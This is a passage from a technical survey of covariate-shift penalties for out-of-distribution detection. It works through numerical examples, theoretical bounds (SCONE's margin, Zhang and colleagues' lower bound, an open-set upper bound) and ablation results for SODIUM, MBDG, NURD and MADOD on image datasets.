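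No choice of loss can remove this dependence. Ruan and colleagues prove that, without some knowledge of the new domain, a learned representation has no general advantage even over a constant one. For every new domain where it does better than the constant, it does worse in many others. The proof counts every domain whose inputs lie outside the training range, however odd. Real shifts are less arbitrary, but doing better than the constant still depends on knowing something about them.

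The sample of shifts can also be too broad. If a generator turns green tomatoes red, a ripeness classifier learns to ignore the colour that indicates ripeness. The damage can be harder to notice in a detector, because the ignored property may matter only for classes absent from the training data. For example, if the generator freely changes the pattern of a horse's coat, the penalty trains the network to ignore stripes. The classifier will still recognise horses, and its accuracy may even improve, but the detector can no longer use the feature that best distinguishes a zebra from a horse.

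| Method | Data needed | Quantity held constant | If the shifts are the wrong ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| SODIUM | Labelled data from several domains and an image generator trained on them | Features of an image and its redrawn copy | Features still move under a missing shift; properties the generator should not have varied are lost |
| MBDG | The same | Class probabilities of an image and its redrawn copy | As for SODIUM, but energy can drift even under the right shifts |
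| IRM | Labelled data sorted by domain | The best final classifier for each domain | A spurious correlation that is equally strong in all training domains survives |
| V-REx | Labelled data sorted by domain | Average loss in each domain | If one domain is merely noisier, the classifier gets worse in the others |
| PCIR | Normal examples sorted by domain | Distribution of normal features | Normal inputs from a new domain can still look anomalous; real differences between domains may disappear |
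| NURD | Labelled data with a recorded nuisance | Independence of features and label from the nuisance | A nuisance that nobody recorded keeps its link to the label |
| WOODS | Labelled ID data and an unlabelled mixture | Share of ID inputs accepted, at zero energy | Shifted inputs of known classes are pushed towards "unknown" |
| SCONE | The same, with shifted inputs in the mixture | Share of ID inputs below a negative energy margin | Shifted inputs far from all ID inputs are pushed towards "unknown" |
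| Contrastive consistency, as in FSCD | Inputs and their perturbed copies | Similarity of an input to its copy, relative to other inputs | Features are consistent only under the perturbations used in training |

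## Mathematical arguments for and against the penalty

### A worked example

The made-up detector in the comparison of the three tests had scores that barely varied, and its penalty was either absent or perfect. A second invented example shows what a partial penalty does when the scores of known inputs and outliers overlap. It uses a knownness score, so a high value here means that the input is probably known:

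$$t = s + wv.$$

The class feature $s$ measures how much the input looks like one of the known classes. It is normally distributed with variance 1 and a mean of 2 for known inputs and 0 for outliers. The nuisance $v$ is 0 on clean data and −2 after a shift such as snow. Training sets the weight $w$.

For two unit-variance normal distributions, the AUROC is $\Phi(\Delta/\sqrt{2})$, where $\Delta$ is the difference between the means and $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. On clean data $v$ is 0, so the weight $w$ has no effect and the AUROC is $\Phi(1.41) \approx 0.92$. With $w = 1$, snow lowers the mean score of known inputs from 2 to 0, which is also the mean for outliers in clear weather. The AUROC for snowy known inputs against clear-weather outliers is therefore 0.50, no better than guessing.

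A paired penalty compares each known input with its shifted copy. The two scores differ by $2w$, so the squared difference is $4w^2$. This is a ridge penalty, meaning a penalty on the squared size of a weight. Suppose the rest of the training loss favours $w = 1$, perhaps because the auxiliary outliers came from a snowier place than the known images, and that moving away from 1 costs $(w-1)^2$. Training then minimises

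$$(w-1)^2 + 4\lambda w^2, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad w = \frac{1}{1+4\lambda}.$$

With $\lambda = 1$, the weight $w$ is 0.2, and the AUROC rises from 0.50 to about 0.87. Removing the nuisance completely would give 0.92, but no finite $\lambda$ reduces $w$ to 0.

If the outliers appear in the same snow, as in a shared-shift test, every score falls by $2w$ and the AUROC is 0.92 whatever the weight. However, a fixed threshold then rejects more known inputs. A threshold of 0.355 accepts 95% of known inputs on clean data, but after the shift it accepts only 36% with $w = 1$, compared with 89% with $w = 0.2$. The penalty can also make some outliers undetectable. Suppose the outliers match the known classes in $s$, with a mean of 2, and differ from clean known inputs only in having $v = -2$, as with the zebra that differs from a horse only in its stripes. The AUROC is then 0.92 with $w = 1$,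 0.61 with $w = 0.2$ and 0.50 with $w = 0$. However, these outliers have the same distribution of $s$ and $v$ as snowy known inputs, so no weight could separate the two groups. The detector has to treat $v = -2$ either as a sign of an unknown class or as harmless.

| Known inputs | Outliers | AUROC, $w = 1$ | AUROC, $w = 0.2$ | AUROC, $w = 0$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Clean | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
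| Shifted | Clean | 0.50 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Shifted | Shifted | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Clean | Different only in $v$ | 0.92 | 0.61 | 0.50 |

A nuisance may also vary from image to image in the same way for known inputs and outliers. It then adds noise without helping to distinguish the two groups. If $v$ has a variance of 1 in both groups, the AUROC at $w = 1$ falls from 0.92 to 0.84, and removing $v$ restores it. Consistent with this, *Spurious-Aware Prototype Refinement for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports that reweighting the training loss and penalising features that depend on a nuisance improves detection of unknown classes that share the nuisance with the known ones.

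So far the shift has not changed $s$. Anthony and colleagues point out that some covariate shifts make the classification task ill-posed even though the set of classes stays the same. Suppose snow covers the car so completely that the mean of $s$ falls from 2 to 0. Nobody could identify the object, and a detector should flag the image. At the clean threshold, the detector with $w = 1$ flags 99% of such images, and the one with $w = 0$ flags 64%. Anthony and colleagues describe a continuum from benign corruptions to artefacts that invalidate the task. Anyone who chooses the shifts for a penalty also chooses, usually without saying so, a point on that continuum.

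### Guarantees for the known classes

The oldest theory of the paired penalty concerns classification. In *Conditional Variance Penalties and Domain Shift Robustness*, Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen (2017) group training images that share both a class and an identity, such as photographs of the same person, and penalise the variance of the prediction within each group. In the worked example, a pair of scores $2w$ apart has variance $w^2$, so this gives the same ridge penalty up to a factor of four. In practice they apply the penalty to the logits. A zero penalty therefore also keeps the energy score constant within each group, which is not true in MBDG.

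Their first theorem assumes that style affects the image linearly and that the classifier is a logistic regression. If style can shift arbitrarily far, ordinary training has an infinite worst-case loss, because a large enough shift turns even a small weight on style into a confident wrong answer. If the penalty is infinitely strong, the worst-case loss approaches the lowest value any such classifier could achieve as the training set grows. The proof requires at least as many grouped examples as style has dimensions. In a simulated problem with 20,000 examples, 500 of them grouped, the penalty cut the error on shifted data from about 51% to almost zero.

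A second theorem covers finite penalties. To a first approximation,

$$\sup_{F \in \mathcal{F}_\xi} \mathbb{E}_F[\ell] \;\approx\; \mathbb{E}_{F_0}[\ell] + \sqrt{\xi}\; C .$$

The left side is the largest expected loss over all style shifts up to size $\xi$. The right side combines the expected loss on the training distribution $F_0$ with a penalty $C$, the average standard deviation of the loss within a group. The best weight for the penalty is therefore $\sqrt{\xi}$. The size $\xi$ is the squared shift relative to the natural variation of style within the groups, so guarding against a shift of half a standard deviation takes $\xi = 0.25$ and a weight of 0.5. The approximation is for small shifts and ignores terms that can matter for larger ones.

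A strong penalty lowers accuracy when there is no shift, so Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen suggest using the largest weight that does not raise the validation loss considerably. This is sensible for a classifier but can miss a problem in a detector. The validation set contains only known classes, so if zebras are an unknown class, the validation loss cannot show that the network has learned to ignore stripes.

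Ming, Yin and Li (2021), in *On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-distribution Detection*, do consider unknown classes, and they prove that a classifier can satisfy an invariance condition and still be fooled. Their model has two classes, $y = 1$ and $y = -1$. The class features are normal with mean $y\mu_{\text{inv}}$ in every domain, while the nuisances $z_e$ are normal with a mean $y\mu_e$ and variance $\sigma_e^2$ that depend on the domain $e$. If there are no more domains than nuisances, and the nuisance means are linearly independent, then some direction $p$ satisfies

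$$\frac{p^\top \mu_e}{\sigma_e^2} = \beta > 0 \quad \text{in every domain.}$$

The best weight on the combined nuisance $p^\top z_e$ is then $2\beta$ in every domain, so a single final classifier is optimal in all of them, as IRM requires, even though it relies on the nuisance.

Two domains are enough to show this. Suppose cows appear with grass in one country, where $\mu_e = (1, 0)$, and with fences in another, where $\mu_e = (0, 1)$, and that both variances are 1. Grass and fences are each unreliable, but their sum is equally informative in both countries, with $\beta \approx 0.71$. If the two classes are equally common, and the classifier is given a field with a lot of grass, a long fence and nothing that resembles either animal, so that $z_e = (2, 2)$, it predicts a cow with probability $1/(1 + e^{-4}) \approx 0.98$. A classifier that used only the class features would give 0.5. A suitable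 choice of $z_e$ can produce any confidence strictly between 0 and 1.

The weakness comes from comparing domains. A paired penalty would detect the combination if its copies varied the grass and the fence separately. The theorem therefore counts against IRM with few domains more than against covariate-shift penalties in general, and it strengthens the case for removing the nuisance if one can find it.

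Ming and colleagues also tested the dependence on photographs of waterbirds and landbirds. They varied the share of each class shown on its usual background and used scenes of water and land as outliers. As that share rose from 50% to 90%, the energy score's FPR95 increased from 59.89% to 74.39%, though with standard deviations of about 12 points over four runs. The classifier labelled 93.9% of the water scenes as waterbirds.

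### What SCONE's margin guarantees

Bai and colleagues offer a proof for SCONE, which holds the energy of ID inputs below a negative margin $\eta$ while it tries to reject unlabelled inputs. Their Proposition 3.1 gives a margin large enough to protect covariate-shifted inputs, under these assumptions:

- The featuriser is fixed, and every covariate-shifted input $x_c$ has an ID input $x$ of the same class whose features lie within a distance $\delta$.
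- There are two classes, and the logits are $f/2$ and $-f/2$, so that $f$ is their difference and its sign decides the class.
- The function $f$ is $L$-Lipschitz, which means that it changes by at most $L$ times the distance between two feature vectors.
- Every ID input is classified correctly and has energy below $\eta$, with no exceptions allowed.

If $\eta < -\log 2 - L\delta/2$, the classifier labels every covariate-shifted input correctly and the detector accepts it.

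The proof starts from the energy,

$$E = -\log\big(e^{f/2} + e^{-f/2}\big).$$

The sum in brackets is at most $2e^{|f|/2}$, so $E \ge -\log 2 - |f|/2$. An ID input with energy below $\eta$ must therefore have

$$|f(x)| > -2\eta - 2\log 2 .$$

Low energy forces the ID input away from the boundary between the classes. If its class is 1, correct classification makes $f(x)$ positive. Moving from $x$ to the shifted input can lower $f$ by at most $L\delta$, which leaves

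$$f(x_c) > -2\eta - 2\log 2 - L\delta .$$

The right side is positive when $\eta$ meets the condition, so the shifted input also gets class 1. The argument for class 2 is symmetric. The detector accepts $x_c$ because it accepts inputs with negative energy, and $E(x_c) \le -|f(x_c)|/2 < 0$.

With $L = 2$ and $\delta = 1$, the margin has to be below −1.69. At $\eta = -2$, every ID input has $|f| > 2.61$, and a shifted input keeps at least 0.61 of that on the correct side. At $\eta = -1$, the ID inputs are only guaranteed $|f| > 0.61$, and a drop of 2 could carry a shifted input across the boundary. (The paper's appendix also states that $E(x_c) \le \eta + \log 2$, which omits a term $L\delta/2$. The conclusion does not need that bound.)

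The guarantee depends on $L$ staying constant as the margin grows. A network can lower the energy of its ID inputs by multiplying $f$ by ten, but this also multiplies $L$ by ten. Suppose an ID input has $f = 1$ and the shift can lower $f$ by 2. After the multiplication, the input has $f = 10$ and the shift can lower $f$ by 20, so the shifted input can still be misclassified. A larger margin helps only if something else, such as a penalty on large weights, limits how steep $f$ becomes.

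The symmetric logits are a more serious restriction. For any value of $f$, the sum $e^{f/2} + e^{-f/2}$ is at least 2, and so

$$E \le -\log 2 \approx -0.69 \quad \text{for every input.}$$

In this model, a detector that flags positive energies can never flag anything. It accepts the snowy car, as expected, but also the deer. SCONE's objective, the share of unlabelled inputs that the detector accepts, is therefore always 100%. The proposition is thus a result about classification under covariate shift and gives no evidence about detecting outliers.

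The claim about acceptance still fails if the threshold is changed. In their experiments, Bai and colleagues set the threshold to accept 95% of ID inputs. In the numerical case above, all ID inputs have energy below −2, so a threshold chosen this way can also be below −2. It would then flag a shifted input with $f = 0.62$, whose energy is about −0.74, even though the classifier labels that input correctly.

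The proof depends on the symmetry assumption, even though that assumption stops the detector from working. Without symmetry, low energy is a poor measure of how far an input is from the boundary. For example, logits of 10 and 9.9 give an energy of about −10.6, which satisfies a margin of −10, although the logits differ by only 0.1.

### A lower bound on error under covariate shift

*The Best of Both Worlds* contains the best-known argument that detection and generalisation conflict. Zhang and colleagues prove it as Theorem 1 and use it to motivate decoupled uncertainty learning (DUL), a training method that tries to avoid the conflict. The theorem is about detectors based on the maximum softmax probability. Write $\ell_{\text{OE}}(x)$ for the outlier exposure loss on a single input, which has its minimum, $\log K$, at a uniform prediction. The theorem is

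$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{shifted}}\big[-\log p_y(x)\big] \;\ge\; C - \mathbb{E}_{\text{outliers}}\sqrt{2\big(\ell_{\text{OE}}(x) - \log K\big)} - 2\,d .$$

The left side is the average cross-entropy on covariate-shifted inputs, which Zhang and colleagues call the generalisation error. The quantity $d$ measures how differently the available classifiers can behave on shifted inputs and on outliers:

$$d = \sup_{f, f'}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\text{shifted}}\,\mathrm{TV}(p_f, p_{f'}) - \mathbb{E}_{\text{outliers}}\,\mathrm{TV}(p_f, p_{f'})\Big).$$

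Here $f$ and $f'$ are any two classifiers the network could represent, $p_f$ and $p_{f'}$ are their predicted probabilities, and TV is the total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities. The value of $d$ is large when some pair of these classifiers disagrees on shifted inputs but agrees on outliers. If no such pair exists, shifted inputs and outliers are hard to tell apart.

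The proof starts from the fact that a low outlier loss means predictions on outliers are close to uniform. If $d$ is small, predictions on shifted inputs must also be close to uniform. But a shifted input, such as a car in snow, has a definite label, so a nearly uniform prediction for it has a high cross-entropy. Lowering the outlier loss therefore raises the lower bound on the error on shifted inputs.

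How high is the floor? The appendix gives the constant, with $\varepsilon$ here in place of the paper's $\lambda$:

$$C = 2\,\mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{TV}\big(p(y|x), \text{uniform}\big) + \mathbb{E}\,H\big(p(y|x)\big) - 1 - 2\varepsilon .$$

All expectations are over shifted inputs, $p(y|x)$ is the true distribution of labels, and $H$ is its entropy. The term $\varepsilon$ is the smallest distance from uniform predictions that any available classifier achieves on shifted inputs and outliers together. It is zero for a network that can set its final weights to zero. If every input has one certain label, $H$ is also zero, and $C = 1 - 2/K$.

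For two classes this constant is 0, so the bound is vacuous because cross-entropy is never negative. For ten classes, $C = 0.8$, and the bound is vacuous whenever the other two terms add up to 0.8 or more. If the model confidently assigns outliers a probability of 0.91 for one class and 0.01 for each of the others, its loss is 1.85 above the minimum. This alone subtracts 1.92 from $C$, which makes the bound vacuous. If fine-tuning reduces the prediction to 0.19 for one class and 0.09 for each of the others, the subtraction is only 0.25. With $d = 0.1$, the theorem then gives a lower bound of about 0.35.

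The emptiness comes partly from the last step of the proof, which uses the inequality $\mathrm{KL} \ge 2\,\mathrm{TV} - 1$, where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Pinsker's inequality, $\mathrm{KL} \ge 2\,\mathrm{TV}^2$, appears elsewhere in the proof and always gives a lower bound at least 0.5 higher. Using it in the last step raises the floor in this example from 0.35 to 0.91, and two-class problems are no longer excluded.

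Even a high lower bound on cross-entropy does not imply that a classifier makes mistakes. A ten-class classifier that always gives the correct class a probability of 0.11 and each of the others just under 0.1 has a cross-entropy of 2.21 and labels every input correctly. The theorem therefore implies only a loss of confidence, although Zhang and colleagues did observe losses of accuracy in their experiments.

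The assumption that $d$ is small is also more demanding than it looks. Suppose some network in the family can accept 95% of shifted inputs and only 55% of outliers. Two classifiers could use that network as a switch, disagreeing on what it accepts and agreeing on what it rejects, which makes $d$ at least 0.95 − 0.55 = 0.4. At that value, the published bound for ten classes is vacuous. Pinsker's inequality raises the cut-off from 0.4 to 0.9, but the proof of a conflict still weakens as the best possible detector improves. Zhang and colleagues defend a small $d$ by arguing that outliers are extremely diverse and some closely resemble known inputs, but $d$ depends on averages, so a minority of hard outliers cannot keep it small.

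The effect of a covariate-shift penalty on the bound depends on which classifiers $d$ is defined over. In the worked example, suppose that the featuriser outputs only the score $t$ and that only the final layer can vary. With $w = 1$, shifted known inputs and clean outliers have the same distribution of $t$, so $d = 0$ and the conflict is as sharp as it can be. With $w = 0$, a threshold halfway between the means accepts 84% of the shifted inputs and 16% of the outliers, so the penalty loosens the bound by raising $d$ to 0.68.

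If the family includes every function of $s$ and $v$, $d$ is 1 before any penalty, because snowy known inputs have $v = -2$ and clear-weather outliers have $v = 0$. Restricting the network to functions that ignore $v$ reduces $d$ to 0.68, which tightens the bound, but shrinking the family can never increase $d$. The theorem therefore supports a penalty only if the penalty is viewed as improving the features that a later classifier uses, and it cannot show that the actual error falls.

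The theorem does not cover energy-based detectors, but Zhang and colleagues give a plausible argument from gradient descent, though not a proof, that they have the same problem. On an outlier, the gradient of the energy loss with respect to each logit is proportional to that logit's softmax probability, so it is largest for the largest logit. With logits of 5 and 1, the larger one is pushed down about 55 times as hard, so training tends to flatten the prediction.

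An independent experiment is consistent with the direction of the argument. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) compared ordinary training with outlier exposure on CIFAR-10. Outlier exposure improved detection for most sets of unknown classes but made the classifier less accurate under covariate shift.

Later work extends the theorem to data that change over time. *Temp-SCONE* (Naiknaware, Singh and colleagues, 2025) gives a lower bound on the change in error between two time steps. This bound also rises as the outlier losses fall. It includes a term for falling confidence, which comes from assuming that the entropy of the true labels grows by at least the fall in the classifier's confidence plus a constant $Z_t$, which can be negative. If every image has one certain label, the entropy is zero at both times, so the fall in confidence and $Z_t$ must add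 up to zero or less. Both appear in the bound, so together they cannot raise it in that case. *T-QPM* (2026) restates the result for vision-language models, which learn from images paired with text.

### An upper bound for new domains with unknown classes

A lower bound can show that a method must fail, whereas an upper bound limits how badly it can do. Wang, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *The Finer the Better*, give an upper bound for open-set domain generalisation, in which a classifier trained on several source domains meets both a new domain and new classes. It accompanies their method SeeCLIP, which adapts the vision-language model CLIP and generates artificial unknowns that closely resemble known classes. For any classifier $h$,

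$$R^t(h) \;\le\; \sum_{i=1}^{M}\pi_i^* R^i(h) + \frac{\gamma + \rho}{2} + \lambda_{\mathcal{H}} + \pi^{\text{unk}}\, R^{\text{OS}}(h).$$

$R^t(h)$ is the risk in the target domain and $R^i(h)$ the risk in source domain $i$. The weights $\pi_i^*$ define the mixture of source domains whose inputs are closest to those of the target. $\gamma$ is the distance between that mixture and the target, and $\rho$ is the largest distance between any two mixtures of the sources. The ideal joint risk $\lambda_{\mathcal{H}}$ measures how well a single classifier could do on both the target and the closest mixture. $\pi^{\text{unk}}$ is the share of target inputs from unknown classes, and the open-space risk $R^{\text{OS}}(h)$ is the fraction of those inputs that $h$ assigns to a known class.

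For example, assume that the weighted source risk is 0.05, $\gamma = 0.3$, $\rho = 0.1$ and $\lambda_{\mathcal{H}} = 0.02$, and that 20% of the target inputs are unknown and the classifier accepts 30% of them. The bound is then 0.05 + 0.20 + 0.02 + 0.06 = 0.33. The distances between domains account for more than half of it.

The bound is useful only if the target is close to some mixture of the sources and one classifier works well on both. Checking either condition in advance requires data from the target, and $\lambda_{\mathcal{H}}$ also requires its labels. Unknown classes make the first condition harder to meet, because $\gamma$ measures the distance between sources that contain only known classes and a target that also contains unknown ones. This distance is usually defined as twice the largest difference, over a family of classifiers, in how often a classifier flags inputs from the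 two distributions. If unknown classes make up 20% of the target, a perfect detector flags that 20% and none of the sources, so a family that contains one has $\gamma \ge 0.4$. The bound is then at least 0.2 even though the detector makes no mistakes.

Wang and colleagues argue that SeeCLIP's more detailed class descriptions lower the source risk and that its artificial unknowns lower the open-space risk. Neither argument covers the distances $\gamma$ and $\rho$, which are the natural targets for a covariate-shift penalty. If one measures these distances between features, a penalty that aligns the domains reduces $\rho$, and it reduces $\gamma$ to the extent that the new domain differs in the same ways as the old ones. As with PCIR, mapping every image to one point would also shrink the distances, but it would raise the source and open-space risks. A penalty therefore lowers the bound only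 if the distances shrink by more than those risks grow, and the bound doesn't show when that will happen.

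## Ablation experiments that switch the penalty on and off

An ablation experiment trains the same network with and without one part of a method and compares the results. For covariate-shift penalties, the best-documented example is the ablation of SODIUM. Wang and colleagues trained a network with cross-entropy alone, then added the feature penalty $R_{\text{DG}}$, and then the outlier term $R_{\text{OOD}}$.

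### Three versions of SODIUM

The ablation experiments used three image collections. ColoredMNIST has 70,000 images of red and green digits in three domains. PACS has 9,991 photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches in seven classes, such as dogs, guitars and houses. VLCS combines four older photograph collections and has 10,729 images of people, dogs, chairs, cars and birds.

Each run was a shared-shift test with one domain and one class held out. On ColoredMNIST, the held-out class was a single digit, such as 9. Wang and colleagues repeated the test until at least 40% of the classes had been used as the outlier, with two random seeds each time.

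They scored every network with four detectors. The softmax and energy scores use the network's outputs, and the other two use its features. Deep deterministic uncertainty (DDU) estimates how densely the training data fill the region around a new input, and a one-class support vector machine (OCSVM) draws a boundary around the training data. The table gives the AUROC in per cent.

| Data set | Added terms | Softmax | Energy | DDU | OCSVM | Mean |
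|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ColoredMNIST | None | 48.9 | 50.4 | 52.2 | 51.8 | 50.8 |
| ColoredMNIST | $R_{\text{DG}}$ | 67.4 | 67.3 | 73.7 | 59.6 | 67.0 |
| ColoredMNIST | $R_{\text{DG}}$ and $R_{\text{OOD}}$ | 81.8 | 81.6 | 74.9 | 73.0 | 77.8 |
| PACS | None | 78.0 | 80.1 | 55.6 | 49.5 | 65.8 |
| PACS | $R_{\text{DG}}$ | 78.8 | 80.9 | 73.0 | 65.6 | 74.6 |
| PACS | $R_{\text{DG}}$ and $R_{\text{OOD}}$ | 84.8 | 87.9 | 85.7 | 58.7 | 79.3 |
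| VLCS | None | 69.6 | 72.0 | 58.0 | 35.5 | 58.8 |
| VLCS | $R_{\text{DG}}$ | 69.2 | 72.5 | 60.9 | 69.5 | 68.0 |
| VLCS | $R_{\text{DG}}$ and $R_{\text{OOD}}$ | 75.0 | 78.6 | 80.1 | 68.3 | 75.5 |

In the mean results, the penalty adds more than the outlier term on every data set. The penalty adds 16.2 points on ColoredMNIST, 8.8 on PACS and 9.2 on VLCS. The outlier term then adds a further 10.8, 4.7 and 7.5 points, respectively.

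But the mean gains on PACS and VLCS are misleading, because they come mostly from one or two detectors. With the energy score, the penalty alone added 0.8 points on PACS and 0.4 on VLCS. Nearly all of the mean gain on PACS came from DDU and OCSVM, which rose by 17.4 and 16.1 points. On VLCS, OCSVM rose by 34.0 points, and without it the mean gain falls from 9.2 points to 1.0.

That jump of 34.0 points is also less impressive than it looks, because the detector started well below chance. With an AUROC of 35.5%, it usually ranked known inputs as stranger than outliers, and reversing its score would have given 64.5%. There was little reason to pick this detector when the energy score reached 72.0% on the same network. If we compare the best detector in each row, the penalty adds less than one point on either PACS or VLCS.

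The outlier term's effects followed the opposite pattern. It raised the energy score's AUROC by 7.0 points on PACS and 6.2 on VLCS, but lowered OCSVM's AUROC by 6.9 and 1.2 points, respectively.

The standard errors on VLCS are large. The energy score gains 6.2 points there, but the two means being compared have standard errors of 7.9 and 6.4. Some of that spread reflects how hard each held-out class is to detect, which affects all three versions alike, so a paired comparison might be more precise, but Wang and colleagues don't give one. OCSVM's gain on VLCS is hard to attribute to chance, even with standard errors of about 6 on each mean.

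The penalty may still have made the energy score more stable. As the earlier worked example showed, AUROC in a shared-shift test does not change when all the scores move by the same amount, even if that movement makes a threshold chosen on clean data unreliable. SODIUM reports only AUROC and classification accuracy, so its table would not show a more stable threshold on PACS and VLCS.

ColoredMNIST is different because the penalty helped all four detectors, by between 7.8 and 21.6 points. Ordinary training failed on this two-class task. Its accuracy averaged 34.7% and was 10.2% in the domain where the link between colour and label reverses, so the network was evidently classifying by colour. Full SODIUM reached 67.1% in that domain. On PACS, full SODIUM raised accuracy from 84.5% to 85.9%, and on VLCS it lowered accuracy from 80.3% to 78.3%. The penalty seems to matter most for detection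 when the network has learned the wrong property, such as colour.

The table has no version with the outlier term alone, so it doesn't show how much the penalty contributed to the 87.9% that the energy score reached on PACS with both terms. The penalty was nearly redundant if the outlier term alone would have given 87%, but essential if it would have given 81%. In the second case, the penalty may have stopped the network from recognising generated outliers by the decoder's artefacts.

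Wang and colleagues also ran MBDG, whose penalty acts on class probabilities. These runs compare penalising probabilities with penalising features better than their two-dimensional plots do. With the energy score, MBDG reached 59.9% on ColoredMNIST, 78.5% on PACS and 71.9% on VLCS, compared with 67.3%, 80.9% and 72.5% for $R_{\text{DG}}$ alone. With DDU on PACS, the gap was much wider, at 53.9% against 73.0%. This supports penalising features, but the MBDG runs look weak. Their accuracy in the reversed-colour domain was 19.2%, whereas Robey and colleagues reported 63.5% for the same method. Leaving out one digit changes the task slightly, but hardly enough to explain a 44-point gap.

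### Outliers on familiar backgrounds

A penalty on features helps DDU and OCSVM much more than it helps the energy score, and Zhang and Ranganath (2023) suggest an explanation in *Robustness to Spurious Correlations Improves Semantic Out-of-Distribution Detection*. DDU and OCSVM model the distribution of features, so they have to model every direction in feature space, including those that record only the background. Known inputs and outliers look alike in these directions, and each direction adds estimation error. If the two groups differ in only one direction out of many, the detector has to model that one very accurately. An output score such as the energy score depends on the features only through the final layer, which may already give the background little weight.

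Their experiments concern outliers that share a nuisance with the training data, such as a boat on water for a classifier that has learned waterbirds and landbirds. They used three tasks:

- In a small coloured-digit task, the classifier learned 0 and 1 in red and green, and the outliers were other digits in the same colours.
- Waterbirds was the task of Ming and colleagues, with empty scenes of water or land as the outliers.
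- In CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, the classifier learned to tell blond from non-blond hair, with gender as the nuisance, and the outliers were bald people.

Each task had a version with a moderate correlation between nuisance and label (a strength of 0.7) and one with a strong correlation (0.9).

The training method was NURD, from *Out-of-distribution Generalization in the Presence of Nuisance-Induced Spurious Correlations* (2021). That paper used it for classification tasks, such as predicting pneumonia from X-rays with the area outside the lungs as the nuisance. Its two parts, the example weights and the independence penalty, can be used separately.

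Reweighting produced most of the improvement for output scores. On Waterbirds with a correlation of 0.7, it raised the energy score's AUROC from 82.1% to 86.9% with the penalty switched off. The absolute numbers deserve some caution because Zhang and Ranganath found that Waterbirds results depend on the random seed used to paste the birds onto their backgrounds.

The main tests of the penalty used the Mahalanobis score, which is based on features. Reweighting and the penalty together gave a statistically significant improvement over ordinary training on Waterbirds at both strengths and on CelebA at 0.7. They gave no significant improvement on the digits, or on CelebA at 0.9, where the results varied widely between runs. Because this comparison adds reweighting and the penalty at the same time, it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the penalty. Using the penalty with output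 scores, and reweighting alone with feature scores, gave no consistent benefit. This agrees with SODIUM's results on PACS and VLCS, where a penalty on features mainly helped the detectors that use features.

One of Zhang and Ranganath's tests isolates the form of the penalty. On Waterbirds at 0.9, they compared the full penalty with a simpler one that leaves out the label, and detection was worse with the simpler one. Even the full penalty, at a weight of 1, left some information about the background in the features, and they suspect that removing more of it would improve detection further. The penalty also makes training slower, because the network that estimates the mutual information needs an update after every step of the classifier.

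The method also assumes that the nuisance is known, but it did not need background labels on Waterbirds. Using the outer border of each image as a stand-in for the background gave comparable results.

### Why domain-generalisation methods failed on Waterbirds

Ming and colleagues treated the backgrounds as domains and applied standard methods for domain generalisation. At a correlation of 0.7, the energy score reached an AUROC of 81.0% with ordinary training and between 81.1% and 82.9% with five such methods. The standard errors were about 2 to 3 points, so none of the methods clearly helped.

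Zhang and Ranganath attribute this largely to how the domains were defined. If one domain contains all the water scenes and the other all the land scenes, doing well in one doesn't constrain the classifier in the other. Suppose waterbirds and landbirds are equally common and 90% of each appear on their usual background. A classifier that ignores the bird can give "waterbird" a probability of 0.9 on water and 0.1 on land. Its confidence is right in both domains, so IRM's gradient penalty is zero. Its cross-entropy is 0.33 in both domains, so V-REx's variance penalty is also zero. Neither penalty discourages the classifier from using the background, although the ordinary loss still rewards using the bird.

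Domain-adversarial training has the opposite fault. It trains the network to produce features from which a second network cannot identify the domain. When the domain is the background, features that identify the bird also reveal the background 90% of the time, so the adversarial loss discourages the network from keeping them. Group distributionally robust optimisation, another of the five methods, minimises the loss on the worst-performing group. If the groups are based on background alone, it can change the proportion of water scenes but not the share of waterbirds among them.

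These failures have more to do with the choice of domains than with penalties themselves. IRM and V-REx need domains in which the link between bird and background varies in strength, whereas reweighting needs only one training set in which some birds appear against unusual backgrounds. The underlying weakness remains, and Regmi (2026), in *Image-based Outlier Synthesis With Training Data*, lists spurious correlation in the training set among the factors that make detectors worse.

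### MADOD and feature-space semantic invariance

*MADOD* (Wang, Zhao and Chen, 2024), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, includes the version missing from SODIUM's table. It combines a covariate-shift penalty with meta-learning, which trains a network on many small tasks so that it performs better on new ones. In each task, one randomly chosen known class serves as the outlier, so elephants might be the outliers in one task and dogs in the next. Because these are real training images, the network cannot separate them from known inputs by detecting a decoder's artefacts.

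Each task has two stages. The inner stage updates the final layer on the task's known classes, using cross-entropy plus a penalty on the difference between the outputs for an image and its restyled copy. The outer stage updates the whole network, using cross-entropy plus an energy loss on the stand-in outliers. The penalty therefore trains the final layer directly but can affect the featuriser only through the features' influence on the inner update.

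On PACS, the full method had a mean AUROC of 83.9%. Removing the penalty but keeping the energy loss reduced this to 72.7%. This 11.2-point drop is the best direct evidence that adding a covariate-shift penalty to an outlier term improves detection.

However, the 83.9% is again a mean over detectors: DDU at 88.7%, the softmax score at 81.2% and the energy score at 81.8%. An equal fall in all three would put the energy score near 70.6% without the penalty, far below the 80.1% that SODIUM reported for ordinary training. It seems likelier that the fall was uneven and that DDU, the only one of the three that uses features, lost the most. On VLCS, full MADOD with the energy score averages 69.4% over the four domains, below the 72.0% for ordinary training.

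The outlier term mattered most for another measure, the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR), which is higher when more of a detector's flags are correct. A random detector's AUPR equals the share of outliers in the test, roughly 10% when one digit in ten is unknown. On ColoredMNIST, removing the outlier term and keeping only the penalty cut MADOD's AUPR from 38.5% to 12.9%, little better than guessing.

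*Feature-Space Semantic Invariance* (Wang, Zhao and Chen, 2024), the second method of 2024, has no ablation. It uses almost the same loss as SODIUM, with a different distance between features and one energy margin instead of two. Wang, Zhao and Chen tested it only on ColoredMNIST, where the energy score reached an AUROC of 81.9% and the best competing method reached 63.0%. SODIUM had reached 81.6% on the same data. The new result suggests that one group can repeatedly get the combined loss to work, but it does not show how much the penalty contributes.

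### Perturbed and restyled images in 2025

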